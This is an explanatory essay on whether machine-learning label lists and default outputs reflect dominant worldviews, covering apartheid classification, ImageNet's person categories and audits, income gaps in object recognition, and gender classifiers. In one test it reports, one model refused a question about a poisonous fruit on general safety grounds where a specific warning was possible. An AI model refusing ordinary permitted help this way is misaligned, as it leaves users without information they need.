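# Whether categories and default outputs in machine learning encode dominant worldviews

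## What the claim says and the concepts it needs

Machine learning systems sort people, pictures and sentences into categories and fill in details that a user's request leaves out. Critics from computer science, sociology and philosophy argue that both the categories and the details mostly reflect the worldview of groups that hold power.

A category scheme is the fixed list of labels that a dataset or classifier may assign. The two buttons on body scanners at US airports are an example. *Why we need to rethink the way we classify people*, an extract from D'Ignazio and Klein's book *Data Feminism*, retells the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of these scanners. Before a traveller stepped in, an officer looked at them, decided whether they were male or female, and pressed one of the two buttons. The button loaded a statistical profile of a male or female body, and the scanner raised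 an alert if the traveller's measurements deviated from it. Neither button matched Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, and an alert meant a full-body search.

A default output is what a model produces when the request leaves a choice open. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, put 60 short questions about public rules to seven language models without naming a country. One question was "unemployment insurance and its coverage". When an added instruction required a single answer, 74.5% of the replies to the English questions used US rules. Without that instruction, most English replies compared several countries or stayed general, so the full lean towards the United States appeared only when the models had to give one answer.

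The question is whether categories and defaults like these encode dominant worldviews and, if they do, whether that harms anyone. Both points depend largely on how the categories and defaults come about.

### How categories and defaults get into a system

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a list, and it learns from examples that people have labelled. Teaching Data Fluencies' *Classify*, an online teaching module, explains this with drawings of circles, triangles and rectangles. The training program looks for features that drawings with the same label share and the others lack, such as three corners for triangles and none for circles. Nobody names these features in a modern neural network. The program gradually adjusts a very large number of numerical weights so that the label people chose scores higher than the rest. Given a new drawing, the trained model scores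 every label on its list and returns the one with the highest score. It will label a hexagon as a circle, a triangle or a rectangle because it can only return labels on the list. Developers then share the model without the dataset, as Teaching Data Fluencies point out, so the people who use it seldom see who wrote the list.

Language models start from text instead of a list of labels. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text. For each position *t* it assigns a probability *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) to the token that actually comes next, given the tokens before it, and training lowers the sum of −log *p* over the whole collection. The model therefore learns to assign high probability to whatever the writers of that text tended to write. Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*, a course text,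 puts the size of such collections at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, from books, websites and scientific papers. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts this with the older practice of training each model for one task on a dataset tailored to it. Nobody can read a trillion tokens, so a critic looking for a worldview cannot read all of the training text, as they could a list of labels.

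Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, describes a common order. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then favours the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well on some measure. Developers vary this process. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compared pretrained and finished versions of six open models, lists one model that went through reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and an experimental version of OLMo 3 that skipped fine-tuning altogether. Comparing versions of a model from different stages is the most direct way to find out when a default entered, but most commercial developers don't release the intermediate versions. Some do publish what they intend. *Claude's Constitution*, by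 Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the document in training.

When a prompt leaves something open, the model still has to produce a next token, and it assigns a probability to every candidate. Temperature controls how closely the program keeps to the most likely one. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that, at some point in an answer about unemployment, the model assigns a probability of 60% to a US agency and 40% to a British one. At a temperature of 1, it names the US agency six times in ten. At 0.1, the temperature Wang and Suresh used, odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it names the US agency about 98% of the time. A moderate lean in the probabilities can therefore become a nearly uniform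 default, so the make-up of the training text can't be read directly from the outputs.

Defaults also include an answer's framing, meaning its assumptions, emphasis and point of view. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree and got a symmetrical crown on a lone trunk with no visible roots. Adding that the user was from Iran changed the style but left the shape much the same. They also asked four chatbots 14 questions, including what a human being is. GPT-3.5 could list rival conceptions of the human when asked for them, which suggests that its training text contained them but its default answer left them out. If so, training on more varied text may do little to change the default. However, the researchers asked each chatbot each question only once and present the exercise as a way to raise questions, so it illustrates how a default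 could omit views a model can produce but doesn't show how common this is.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a list of labels carries a point of view is older than machine learning. Its standard source is Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification in medicine, nursing and government. They describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things in order to do some kind of work. Ideally, the system follows consistent principles, its boxes never overlap, and it has a box for everything. Bowker and Star found no working system that met all these conditions and doubted that any could. They also noticed that people stop seeing the boxes once they are in use, until something breaks down or somebody objects. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) extends the argument about purpose to machine learning. It argues that people form categories to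 suit what they are doing, and that a machine's categories likewise make sense only in light of some goal.

Bowker and Star's harshest case is race classification in South Africa under apartheid. Two laws of 1950 required the state to assign everyone to a racial group, which determined where they could live and work. There were four main groups: Europeans, Asiatics, "coloureds" (the regime's word for people of mixed descent) and "natives". The law required definite classifications but had no scientific definition of race, so the board that heard disputed cases relied on appearance and "general acceptance and repute". Officials examined profiles and earlobes. In the "pencil test" they pushed a pencil into a person's hair, and if it stayed, the person could not count as coloured. Bowker and Star report that about 100,000 people applied for reclassification and that the authorities approved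 few of the applications. An appeal took fourteen months on average, during which a child might be unable to attend any school without prejudicing the case.

Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the twisting of a life that a formal category does not fit. They apply it to Sandra Laing, who grew up with white parents. When she was ten, officials reclassified her as coloured and expelled her from her white boarding school. From then on, she could legally live at home only as a registered servant. Two years later the state reclassified her as white, but white parents still did not want her in their children's schools. As an adult she lived with a black man and applied to be reclassified again so that they could live together legally.

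Torque was only part of the damage, though. Most black South Africans fitted their category without dispute, and being placed in it subjected them to passbooks, a 72-hour limit on stays in white areas and the threat of deportation to a "homeland". A more accurate sorting procedure would have spared Laing but done nothing for them. The same distinction applies to criticism of machine learning categories. Sometimes the trouble is that a scheme fits certain people badly, and sometimes it is what an institution does to people whom the scheme fits well.

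### Three claims in one

"Categories and defaults encode dominant worldviews" packs together three claims that need quite different support.

The standpoint claim is that every category scheme and every default reflects some point of view. Bowker and Star write that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." Supporting the claim requires showing that a different scheme would fit the same material and give a different picture. Google PAIR's interactive essay *Datasets Have Worldviews* does this with an imaginary classifier that sorts shapes into shaded and unshaded. Its developer wants to know whether it makes more mistakes on circles, triangles or rectangles, and asks people to label the shapes. Some shapes are blobs, and whether the labellers must guess or may write "other" changes which shapes the classifier seems to be biased against, although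 the classifier and its mistakes stay the same. The essay then shows the Seattle skyline with one set of labels such as "building" and "tree", and another with "structure, nonreligious" and "plant, non medicinal".

Defaults also favour some point of view, since a model that must answer has to answer somehow. Askell and Carlsmith concede this about shaping Claude's personality and identity, where "even inaction is a kind of action". The standpoint claim is therefore well supported but weak. It holds of every possible scheme, so it cannot by itself count against any particular one. Bowker and Star themselves call favouring some point of view inescapable and not inherently bad.

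The dominance claim adds that the point of view belongs to a socially powerful group. Writers easily move from the weaker claim to this one. *Temporal Concept Drift and Alignment* (2022), a study of library classification, says Bowker and Star treat classification systems as reflecting "the dominant worldview" of a time and place, but their own sentence refers only to "some point of view". *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) holds that whoever has the power to create a category sees its boundary from their own perspective. That is very likely true, but it concerns power over categories. A doctoral student who writes the labels for an image dataset has that power but may have little other power.

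The missing step is easy to supply for apartheid, because the statutes and the governing party's programme are on record, but for a language model it takes measurement. Someone has to name the group, show independently that it is powerful, and then show that the model's outputs are closer to its outlook than to others. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) attempted the last part by comparing the metaphors that models produced for a concept when the prompt named no culture (the default metaphors) with those they produced for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil. For time, the default metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones, but not significantly closer to the American ones than to the Japanese or Chinese ones. Across all the concepts, the default metaphors did not consistently favour any one culture. Haghighi's rootless tree is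 even harder to link to a group, because it plainly leaves something out, but no one can tell from the picture alone which powerful group, if any, thinks of trees that way.

### Dominant in which population

Even a clear lean means little until someone says what population it is being compared with. The 74.5% of English replies that used US rules may not be a distortion at all relative to the people who wrote the models' training text. Wang and Suresh note that English web text comes disproportionately from American settings, and that only about 8% of the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 were non-English multilingual text. The lean may also match the paid annotators who rate answers in post-training, if a company recruits them mainly in the United States. It looks much more lopsided compared with everyone who types English into a chatbot, including people in India, Nigeria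 and Canada, though only the companies know by how much. For users in the United States, US rules are the right answer. Relative to the world's population, of which the United States has about 4%, the lean is enormous.

Researchers use different standards. *LUCid* (2026) found that most replies to location-dependent questions assumed a Western setting, and compared this with the share of people who live elsewhere. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) asked which users GPT-4o's default answers would suit, and the ratings favoured Western, high-income, and young or middle-aged people. Those ratings came from another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its own defaults may have influenced them.

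The dominant party can also change with the language. When Wang and Suresh asked their questions in Chinese and required a single answer, 53.3% of replies used China's rules. Across all their conditions, models from US companies gave US rules in fewer than 1% of replies to questions in Chinese. A Mandarin speaker in Toronto may therefore get China's rules by default rather than Western ones. A dominant group also need not be the largest, since white South Africans were a minority when they ruled the country. A study showing that a default matches the majority of a population therefore hasn't shown that it matches the most powerful members.

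### What would count as harm

The harm claim is that encoding a point of view wrongs or injures those who do not share it. Injury is a matter of fact, and establishing it requires observing whether people believed an answer, acted on it and lost something. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they studied only outputs. They cite a 2026 report of Canadian accountants correcting AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to their clients, which shows that such errors reach people but not how often. *The Culture Within* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring injury by examining how much a user must add to get a suitable answer. When the prompt described a person's values, the models' answers fitted Anglophone norms better than others by about 20 percentage points. The gap fell to between 5.8 and 7.3 points only when the prompt also named the country. Users elsewhere therefore have to supply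 context that Anglophone users can omit. This resembles the burden Bowker and Star describe, though at far lower stakes, and the study measured answers rather than anyone's time or trouble.

A person can be wronged without any such loss. One can argue that a label demeans someone who never finds out about it, but that case rests as much on moral argument as on data. Epistemic injustice, which has its own philosophical literature, is a wrong done to someone as a knower, for instance by disbelieving them or lacking the concepts to understand them.

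A default can also cause harm without involving dominance. For example, a rich American who asks about taxes in Chinese and gets China's rules may lose money as a result, but nobody would say that the default marginalized a powerless group.

Researchers sort the harms into two broad kinds, and the US census, which D'Ignazio and Klein discuss, has examples of both. Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted, named or left out. Until the 2000 census, people of mixed descent had to choose a single race, and many objected that no single box described them. Allocative harm comes from withholding a good or an opportunity. Census counts determine voting districts and the division of billions of dollars in federal money, so a neighbourhood whose undocumented residents avoid the form loses political representation and funding. A remedy for one kind of harm can threaten to cause the other.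 When multiracial families campaigned to be allowed to tick several boxes, the Congressional Black Caucus and several Black and Latino civil rights groups opposed them, fearing that the change would dilute their communities' political voice.

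## Lists of categories in image datasets

An image classifier can return only the labels on its list, because the last step of its calculation chooses among them. The shape classifier, for example, had no label for a hexagon, so it could not identify one.

### Why some label always wins

The score *z*ₖ that the network gives to label *k* can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

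*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The sum runs over all the labels on the list, so the probabilities add up to 1 and a listed label always has the highest probability. Suppose a classifier has only the labels "vase", "football" and "teapot", and is given a photo of a calabash, a dried gourd that people use as a bowl or bottle. The labels' scores are 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "vase" gets 66.5%, "football" 24.5% and "teapot" 9%.

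Scores of −4, −5 and −6 would mean that the network had found almost no evidence in the picture for any of the three labels. The probabilities would still be 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. The 66.5% therefore reflects how much higher "vase" scored than the other two labels, and a user can't infer from it that the object is a vase.

Engineers can avoid forcing the program to choose a category by converting each score to a probability separately, with 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). A score of −4 for "vase" then becomes 1.8%, and the program can return no label. It still cannot return "calabash", because changing the formula does not add that word to the list of categories.

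Category lists in image datasets leave out many household objects. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) searched the category lists of seven image datasets for the 100 objects, calabashes and earthen pots among them, that appeared least often in a collection of household photos from 63 countries. ImageNet, for years the main dataset for training and comparing image classifiers, had 8 of them in its standard list of 1,000 categories. Open Images, with nearly 20,000 categories, had 61, and 34 objects were on none of the seven lists. But any list of 1,000 categories will leave out uncommon objects, and this count combines objects from rich and poor homes, so it does not by itself show whose belongings the lists are more likely to omit.

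### From a dictionary to labels for people

ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English developed at Princeton in the 1980s, which groups nouns by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), written partly by people who had helped to build ImageNet, describes how the team collected the images. For each noun, the team queried several image search engines in several languages. Only about a tenth of the results were right, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a noun, its definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that matched the noun. Pictures on which enough workers agreed went into the dataset, which grew to 14,197,122 images in 21,841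 categories, 2,832 of them for people.

The team asked workers whether a picture fitted a noun, but never whether a picture could show what the noun described. It required more agreement for difficult nouns, which should have kept images out of the categories for nouns that cannot be pictured. Yang and colleagues give two reasons why this often failed. Workers tend to say yes when asked whether something is in a picture. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures for a word, so a search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume, and workers reasonably accept them.

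A dictionary has good reason to include "loser" because people use the word, but when a dataset attaches it to a stranger's photo, the label becomes a judgement of that person.

### *Excavating AI* and the audit

In September 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay on these judgements. They found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser", a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat under "snob" and a young woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac". They compare this labelling to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces and bodies. They also criticise the hierarchy of categories, which placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", itself under "sensualist". This placement is their best evidence for the claim that categories encode dominant worldviews, because it treats being intersex as a kind of sexual appetite,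 an outsider's view that has long had official backing.

Alongside the essay they released ImageNet Roulette, a website that labelled the face in an uploaded photo. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls it a provocation that lets the training set "speak for itself". It was a fair way to publicise what the list contained, but a poor guide to what classifiers in use were doing. They had trained it only on the categories of people, so it labelled every face with one of them. Most researchers used the 1,000-category subset from ImageNet's annual contest, which had just three categories of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so classifiers trained on it could not apply labels such as "kleptomaniac".

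Yang and colleagues on the ImageNet team began auditing its categories in the autumn of 2018 and submitted their audit for review in August 2019, a month before the essay appeared. They made two cuts to the list.

Twelve graduate students from four countries, all in the researchers' department, labeled each of the 2,832 categories as offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive categories included slurs and profanity. Sensitive ones could offend if misapplied, and the instructions gave "Russian", "Christian", "woman" and "thief" as examples. The students were told to flag a category if they could think of any reason against including it. They flagged 1,593 categories, or 56%, which contained 600,040 images. Besides slurs, the flagged categories included "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "Anglo-Saxon".

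For the second cut, crowd workers rated how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239 categories, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team mixed in 20 control words with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "irreligionist", and discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on them. Each category got an average of about nine ratings. The median score was 2.6, and only 158 categories reached 4, the threshold the researchers chose after looking at the results. "Rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) passed, while "bookworm" (3.77) and "job candidate" (2.64) did not.

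A word therefore counts as "visual" here if raters can easily picture it, even if a photograph can't show whether the word is true of someone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although the only visible sign that someone is a daughter is that she is female. Familiarity also affected the scores, with "peasant" at 3.36 and "cotter", a word for a Scottish peasant, at 1.70. "Bridegroom" also scored 5, and the researchers call the imagery behind that score culturally biased, so a word can pass the test because of a strong stereotype even though the test was meant to remove labels that depend on stereotypes.

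They also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It was correct 63.8% of the time on those that had passed the second test and 53% on those that had failed it. Yet it scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed old artefacts. High accuracy shows that the pictures under a label resemble one another, but the resemblance may have nothing to do with whether the label is true.

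Finally, crowd workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 139 of the remaining categories. On average, 6.2% of people were recorded as having dark skin, compared with 66.4% in the category "rapper". The team kept these annotations private because a wrong one could distress the person in the photo. They also proposed a tool that would rebalance a category on request.

ImageNet's *Towards Fairer Datasets*, a web statement from September 2019, says that the team had disabled downloads of the full dataset that January. In a later notice, the team reports removing 2,702 categories of people, leaving 130, slightly fewer than the 158 in the audit. The team left the contest's 1,000 categories unchanged but made a version of the images with blurred faces. No one can recall the copies that people had already downloaded. Crawford and Paglen also point out that removal prevents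 outsiders from examining the data behind systems still in use.

### Is this only a cleaning problem?

An engineer might argue that none of this amounts to a worldview, because the 2009 team tried to remove every noun that WordNet marked as offensive or derogatory, and a better filter has now caught the ones the first filter missed. This argument is right about slurs, since nobody needs them as image labels.

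"Debtor", "snob" and "philanthropist" are not slurs, and a filter for rude words would pass the last one. These labels assume that a photograph can show a person's character or status, and recognising that fault takes a judgement about what photographs can show. ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, a difference in rank that a person's face does not reveal. Once someone has made that judgement, such categories can be deleted, and the second cut removed 1,081 categories for roughly this reason. The cleaning view is therefore more defensible than Crawford and Paglen's essay might suggest, provided that cleaning includes asking what a label assumes.

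Crawford does not think technical means alone can solve the problem. The essay argues that there is no neutral standpoint from which to build training data, and that deleting offensive terms or balancing demographics offers no "easy technical 'fix'". When the ImageNet team announced its removals, she and Paglen applauded it for "taking the first step" but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues (The Art Newspaper, 2019). *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) acknowledges that the dataset's categories of people have since been updated, though its subtitle still refers to "the limits of automated essentialism".

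Crawford's claim that every list takes a point of view is compatible with complaints about particular labels. On her account, no revision could produce a neutral list, but a list can still get better. The essay gives the example of the Library of Congress, which shelved gay-themed books under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until 1972, when it stopped after a sustained campaign by a group within the American Library Association. For Crawford, the important question is who gets to decide what images mean, and improving a list does not answer it.

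Deleting labels also has a more practical limit, since it cannot add missing labels or fix a good label that has too narrow a range of pictures.

### Weddings and soap

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced the country of origin of part of ImageNet and found that about 45% of those pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. They also asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures online, from communities they identified with, for various labels, including "bridegroom". A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to mistake the bridegrooms in these pictures for chain mail, a kind of armour. The researchers show only categories where the difference was noticeable, so the study establishes that such failures happened but doesn't give an overall rate.

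In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) measured how recognition accuracy varied with household income and country. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household items that records each family's income, to test five commercial recognition services and one model trained on public data. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's first five guesses matched the item. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia or Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems identified a bar of soap in a Nepali home as food. The researchers attributed the gaps to where the training pictures came from and to the practice of collecting them with English search terms, since searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns quite different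 pictures than searching in English.

This is better evidence for the dominance claim than anything in the list of people, because the studies identify the favoured group and measure its wealth independently. However, it concerns the pictures more than the categories, since people in Nepal and Britain agree on what soap is.

Part of the measured gap may also come from Dollar Street's labels. Some photos are labelled by purpose, so a clay pot that keeps food cool appears under "refrigerator", and a system that answers "pot" is marked wrong. Nwatu and colleagues found a mismatch between the label and the object in about 38% of cases. They replaced the labels with descriptions of function, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep", and tested how well CLIP, a widely used model from 2021 that matches pictures to text, retrieved the right photos. The gap between richer and poorer homes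 shrank by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP, and by 11 for SigLIP 2, a model from 2025. Retrieval got worse overall, though, because CLIP returned pictures of dishes for "cleans dishes". Combining the name and the function improved retrieval for poorer homes but made it slightly worse for richer ones.

Systems newer than those of 2019 still show the gap. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well a classifier will handle unfamiliar pictures, found on 1,600 Dollar Street photos that better classifiers were more accurate for every income group, but that the gains were larger for richer homes. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on everyday photos with 100 possible labels. Four models with downloadable weights got 63% to 64% right, against 50% for an older classifier trained for the task, but their mistakes were three to five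 times more clustered by place. Most of those photos came from the United States, so the clustering doesn't show that poor countries fared worse. On one of two sets of wildlife photos, the newer models' errors were less clustered than the older one's. None of these tests covers the leading chat models of 2026 on photos from rich and poor homes, and the size of the gap in those models remains an open question.

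### Models that answer in free text

Chat models that accept pictures don't choose from a fixed list of objects. They still use softmax, but over tokens, which can spell any word, so such a model can answer "calabash" or say that it doesn't know.

A model that isn't limited to a fixed list of labels can still mistake an object for a more familiar one. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading commercial models on questions paired with pictures from six Asian countries. One picture showed cubes of camphor, which is poisonous to swallow, with the question "Can I eat this?" in Tamil. All three models identified the cubes as sugar. Shown the fruit of *Cerbera odollam*, a poisonous tree, one model gave a correct warning, another refused on general safety grounds, and the third took it for an unripe mango and suggested how to cook it in a curry. The researchers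 chose these cases to illustrate types of failure, so the cases don't show how often such failures happen. But the models could have answered "camphor", so a missing label cannot explain why they didn't.

Fixed lists are also coming back, because they are cheap and fast. Wongso and colleagues studied what they call decision models, which take a question and a set of labels and return probabilities that add up to 1. Most of these models are adapted from language models. Whoever sends the request now writes the list, and can put anything on it. The researchers asked six decision models to rate the residents of 2,000 places around the world for intelligence, morality and three other traits, on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. Where people live is not evidence of their intelligence, but all six models gave lower ratings on every trait to places with higher infant mortality, which the researchers used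 as a proxy for poverty. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, refused 8.8% of the questions about intelligence and rated nearly everywhere else at about 5. The four models with downloadable weights had no way to refuse. Their bias came largely from the underlying language models, and because the list contained only numbers, it came out as a score.

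## Gender and race labels in face analysis

Face analysis software, trained on labelled portraits, can assign a gender, age or race to each face it finds. Most people can tell from a photo whether an object is a chair, but critics doubt that gender or race can be identified from a portrait, which shows only what someone looks like.

### Who labels the faces, and from what

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, read the documentation of 92 face datasets that appeared in research papers between 2014 and 2019. In 33 datasets, every image had a gender label, and 15 of these also had race labels. Gender nearly always had two options. The options for race varied widely. One dataset had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while another used "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" and called these "all the major races in the world". The datasets' makers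 explained how they had assigned gender for only 4 of the 33, and how they had assigned race for 6 of the 15.

Where dataset makers explained their labels, the labels usually came from strangers looking at the picture. Twelve crowd workers judged each portrait in a dataset of American adults. Three workers judged each picture in PubFig, a collection of photos of public figures, and a label was kept only if all three agreed. That rule removes mistakes, but it also removes the faces people disagree about, so a classifier tested on the remaining faces has an easier task than it would in practice. In MORPH, a dataset drawn from public records, the recorded race of 33 people differed from one record to another. The rules for settling these cases, like those for the other two datasets, did not involve asking the person. The MORPH team took the most frequent label or looked at the photos until they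 agreed, and they put people whose race they could not guess under "Other".

Researchers who built gender classifiers mostly took the two labels for granted. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, read 58 papers on the subject, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading venues. Of these, 94.8% assumed that there are exactly two genders, 72.4% that a person's gender cannot change, and 60.3% that it shows in the body (82.1% among papers mainly about gender). Keyes based some of this coding on passing remarks. For example, one team wrote of a face labelled female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!", which Keyes counts as a sign that they thought gender unchangeable. Keyes coded the papers alone, and another reader might have judged such remarks differently. The figure for two genders is more reliable, because most papers either said there were two or listed only two labels.

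Keyes also read 12 studies of online behaviour and similar topics that had used gender recognition software. None mentioned transgender people or noted any limit in how the software defined gender. One study compared the software's labels with words such as "husband" or "mom" in Twitter users' profiles. The two matched for 82% of the women and 86% of the men, so the software's label contradicted the profile for about one person in six, even with only two possible labels.

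### What the commercial services returned

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, examined ten commercial services. Eight classified gender, always with two options. Seven of these used "male" and "female" or their initials. The eighth, Clarifai, used "masculine" and "feminine" and called the feature "gender appearance", which is closer to what a photo can reveal.

Some services also returned a probability for the chosen label. Because there were only two labels, this probability never fell below 0.5, however unclear the photo. Clarifai scored a photo of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. An app that used only the label would have recorded her as female, with no sign that the two scores were almost equal.

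The researchers then tested four services on 2,450 Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their own pictures. Each photo showed one clear, mostly unobstructed face. The researchers counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman. The table shows the percentage of photos each service labelled correctly.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
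|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |

The services misgendered about three in ten trans men. The 27-point gap between #man and #transman is far too large to be chance in samples of this size. The rate for trans men in general may differ, because people who put #transman on a photo may differ from those who don't. Some of the men under #man may also be trans.

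The other three hashtags were #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. Nonbinary people don't identify simply as a man or a woman. The researchers gave all four services 0% for these hashtags without counting anything, because none of the services had a correct label to return. The Root, a US news site, correctly reported that the software "always gets it wrong" for nonbinary people, but this was because of the available labels, regardless of the photo.

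The College Fix's *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex not gender identity* raises the objection that the services recognise sex, which is visible in the structure of a face, and are not faulty when a person's identity differs from it. This explanation suits the words "male" and "female" well enough but fits the results badly. Software that detected sex at birth would have labelled nearly all the trans men female, but these services labelled 70% of them male. They seem to respond to how a face looks, which hormones and make-up can change.

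Keyes rejects gender recognition, however accurate it is, arguing that gender is something people know about themselves and that the software assigns it without asking them. On this view, adding trans people's faces to the training data would make the guesses more accurate but no less of an imposition, and Keyes calls a trans-inclusive version "a contradiction in terms". Others are still trying to repair the technology. *Fairness through Feedback*, a 2025 paper, proposes letting people correct the label. Keyes's conclusion depends heavily on the premise that gender is something people know about themselves. Someone who uses "gender" to mean how strangers perceive a person will reject that premise, and labels from strangers are the right data for that meaning.

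It is also unclear whose outlook the two gender labels reflect. In *Auto-essentialization*, Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) connect the gender binary with colonial rule, under which classifying people by gender was also a way of controlling them by race. Their argument is about the binary's history. Engineers today may have adopted the labels simply because most people around them sort others into men and women, and a majority isn't always the dominant group.

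### An error that the score leaves out

Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 20 of them nonbinary. A test set with only two gender labels, male and female, has no correct label for these 20, so the testers leave them out. The system labels 970 of the other 980 correctly, and its makers report an accuracy of 970/980, or 99.0%. Over everyone in the town, the accuracy is 970/1,000, or 97.0%.

The system is wrong about 10 of the 980 people in the test and all 20 of those outside it, so two thirds of its errors fall on 2% of the population. More generally, if the test omits a share *s* of people whom the system cannot label correctly, and the system's accuracy on the rest is *a*, its accuracy over everyone is *a*(1 − *s*). Better training can raise *a* to 100%, which would fix the 10 errors and take the town's figure to 98%, but raising that figure further would require changing the list.

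The same IBM software gets very different accuracy scores depending on which of the Instagram photos are counted. It correctly classified 98.0% of the photos tagged #woman or #man. Accuracy falls to 90.4% when the photos of trans women and trans men are added, and to 51.7% when all 2,450 photos are counted. The last figure does not estimate accuracy for the general public, because the researchers deliberately collected as many photos for each nonbinary hashtag as for #man.

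The harm a wrong label causes depends on how it is used. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* recounts that in 2019 some ticket machines in Berlin used face analysis to give women a discount for International Women's Day. A woman misclassified as a man would have paid more, a small allocative harm. Keyes worries more about proposals in the research literature to alert an attendant when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom, because police and other users already threaten trans people there. Keyes does not report that anyone had installed such a system.

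### *Gender Shades* and what companies changed

The best-known audit of gender classifiers is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The services' overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, while no service's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%.

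Buolamwini and Gebru used two gender labels, explaining that the services they were testing had only those two. They assigned the labels from each politician's name, title and appearance. They recorded skin type instead of race because race labels are unstable. For this they used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale from dermatology, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each face. The audit exposed very unequal error within the two-label scheme, but it left out people whom neither label fits, so a service could do perfectly on the test and still be wrong about every nonbinary person. It is hard to blame the researchers for this, since anyone who checks a service's answers has to start from the answers it can give.

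In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Public criticism seems to have led the companies named in the first audit to improve. In the Instagram test, published the same year, Microsoft's service was almost perfect on #woman and #man but still wrong about more than a quarter of the trans men.

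Some companies later removed gender labels. In 2020, Google stopped tagging people in photos as "man" or "woman", and IBM gave up general-purpose face analysis. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that inferred gender. By then face recognition had drawn criticism for many reasons, including police use, so these changes can't be credited to *Gender Shades* alone. Removing gender labels may also be more sensible than adding a third, because nonbinary people share no look that a classifier could learn. Scheuerman, quoted in The Root, said that training a system to go beyond two genders "breaks the purpose of the system".

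### The same race labels in four datasets

Identical race labels may also mean different things in different datasets. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) compared four datasets built for fairness research, all of which sort faces into Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. They trained one classifier on each dataset, assuming it would learn the rules the labellers had followed, and then gave all four classifiers the same faces.

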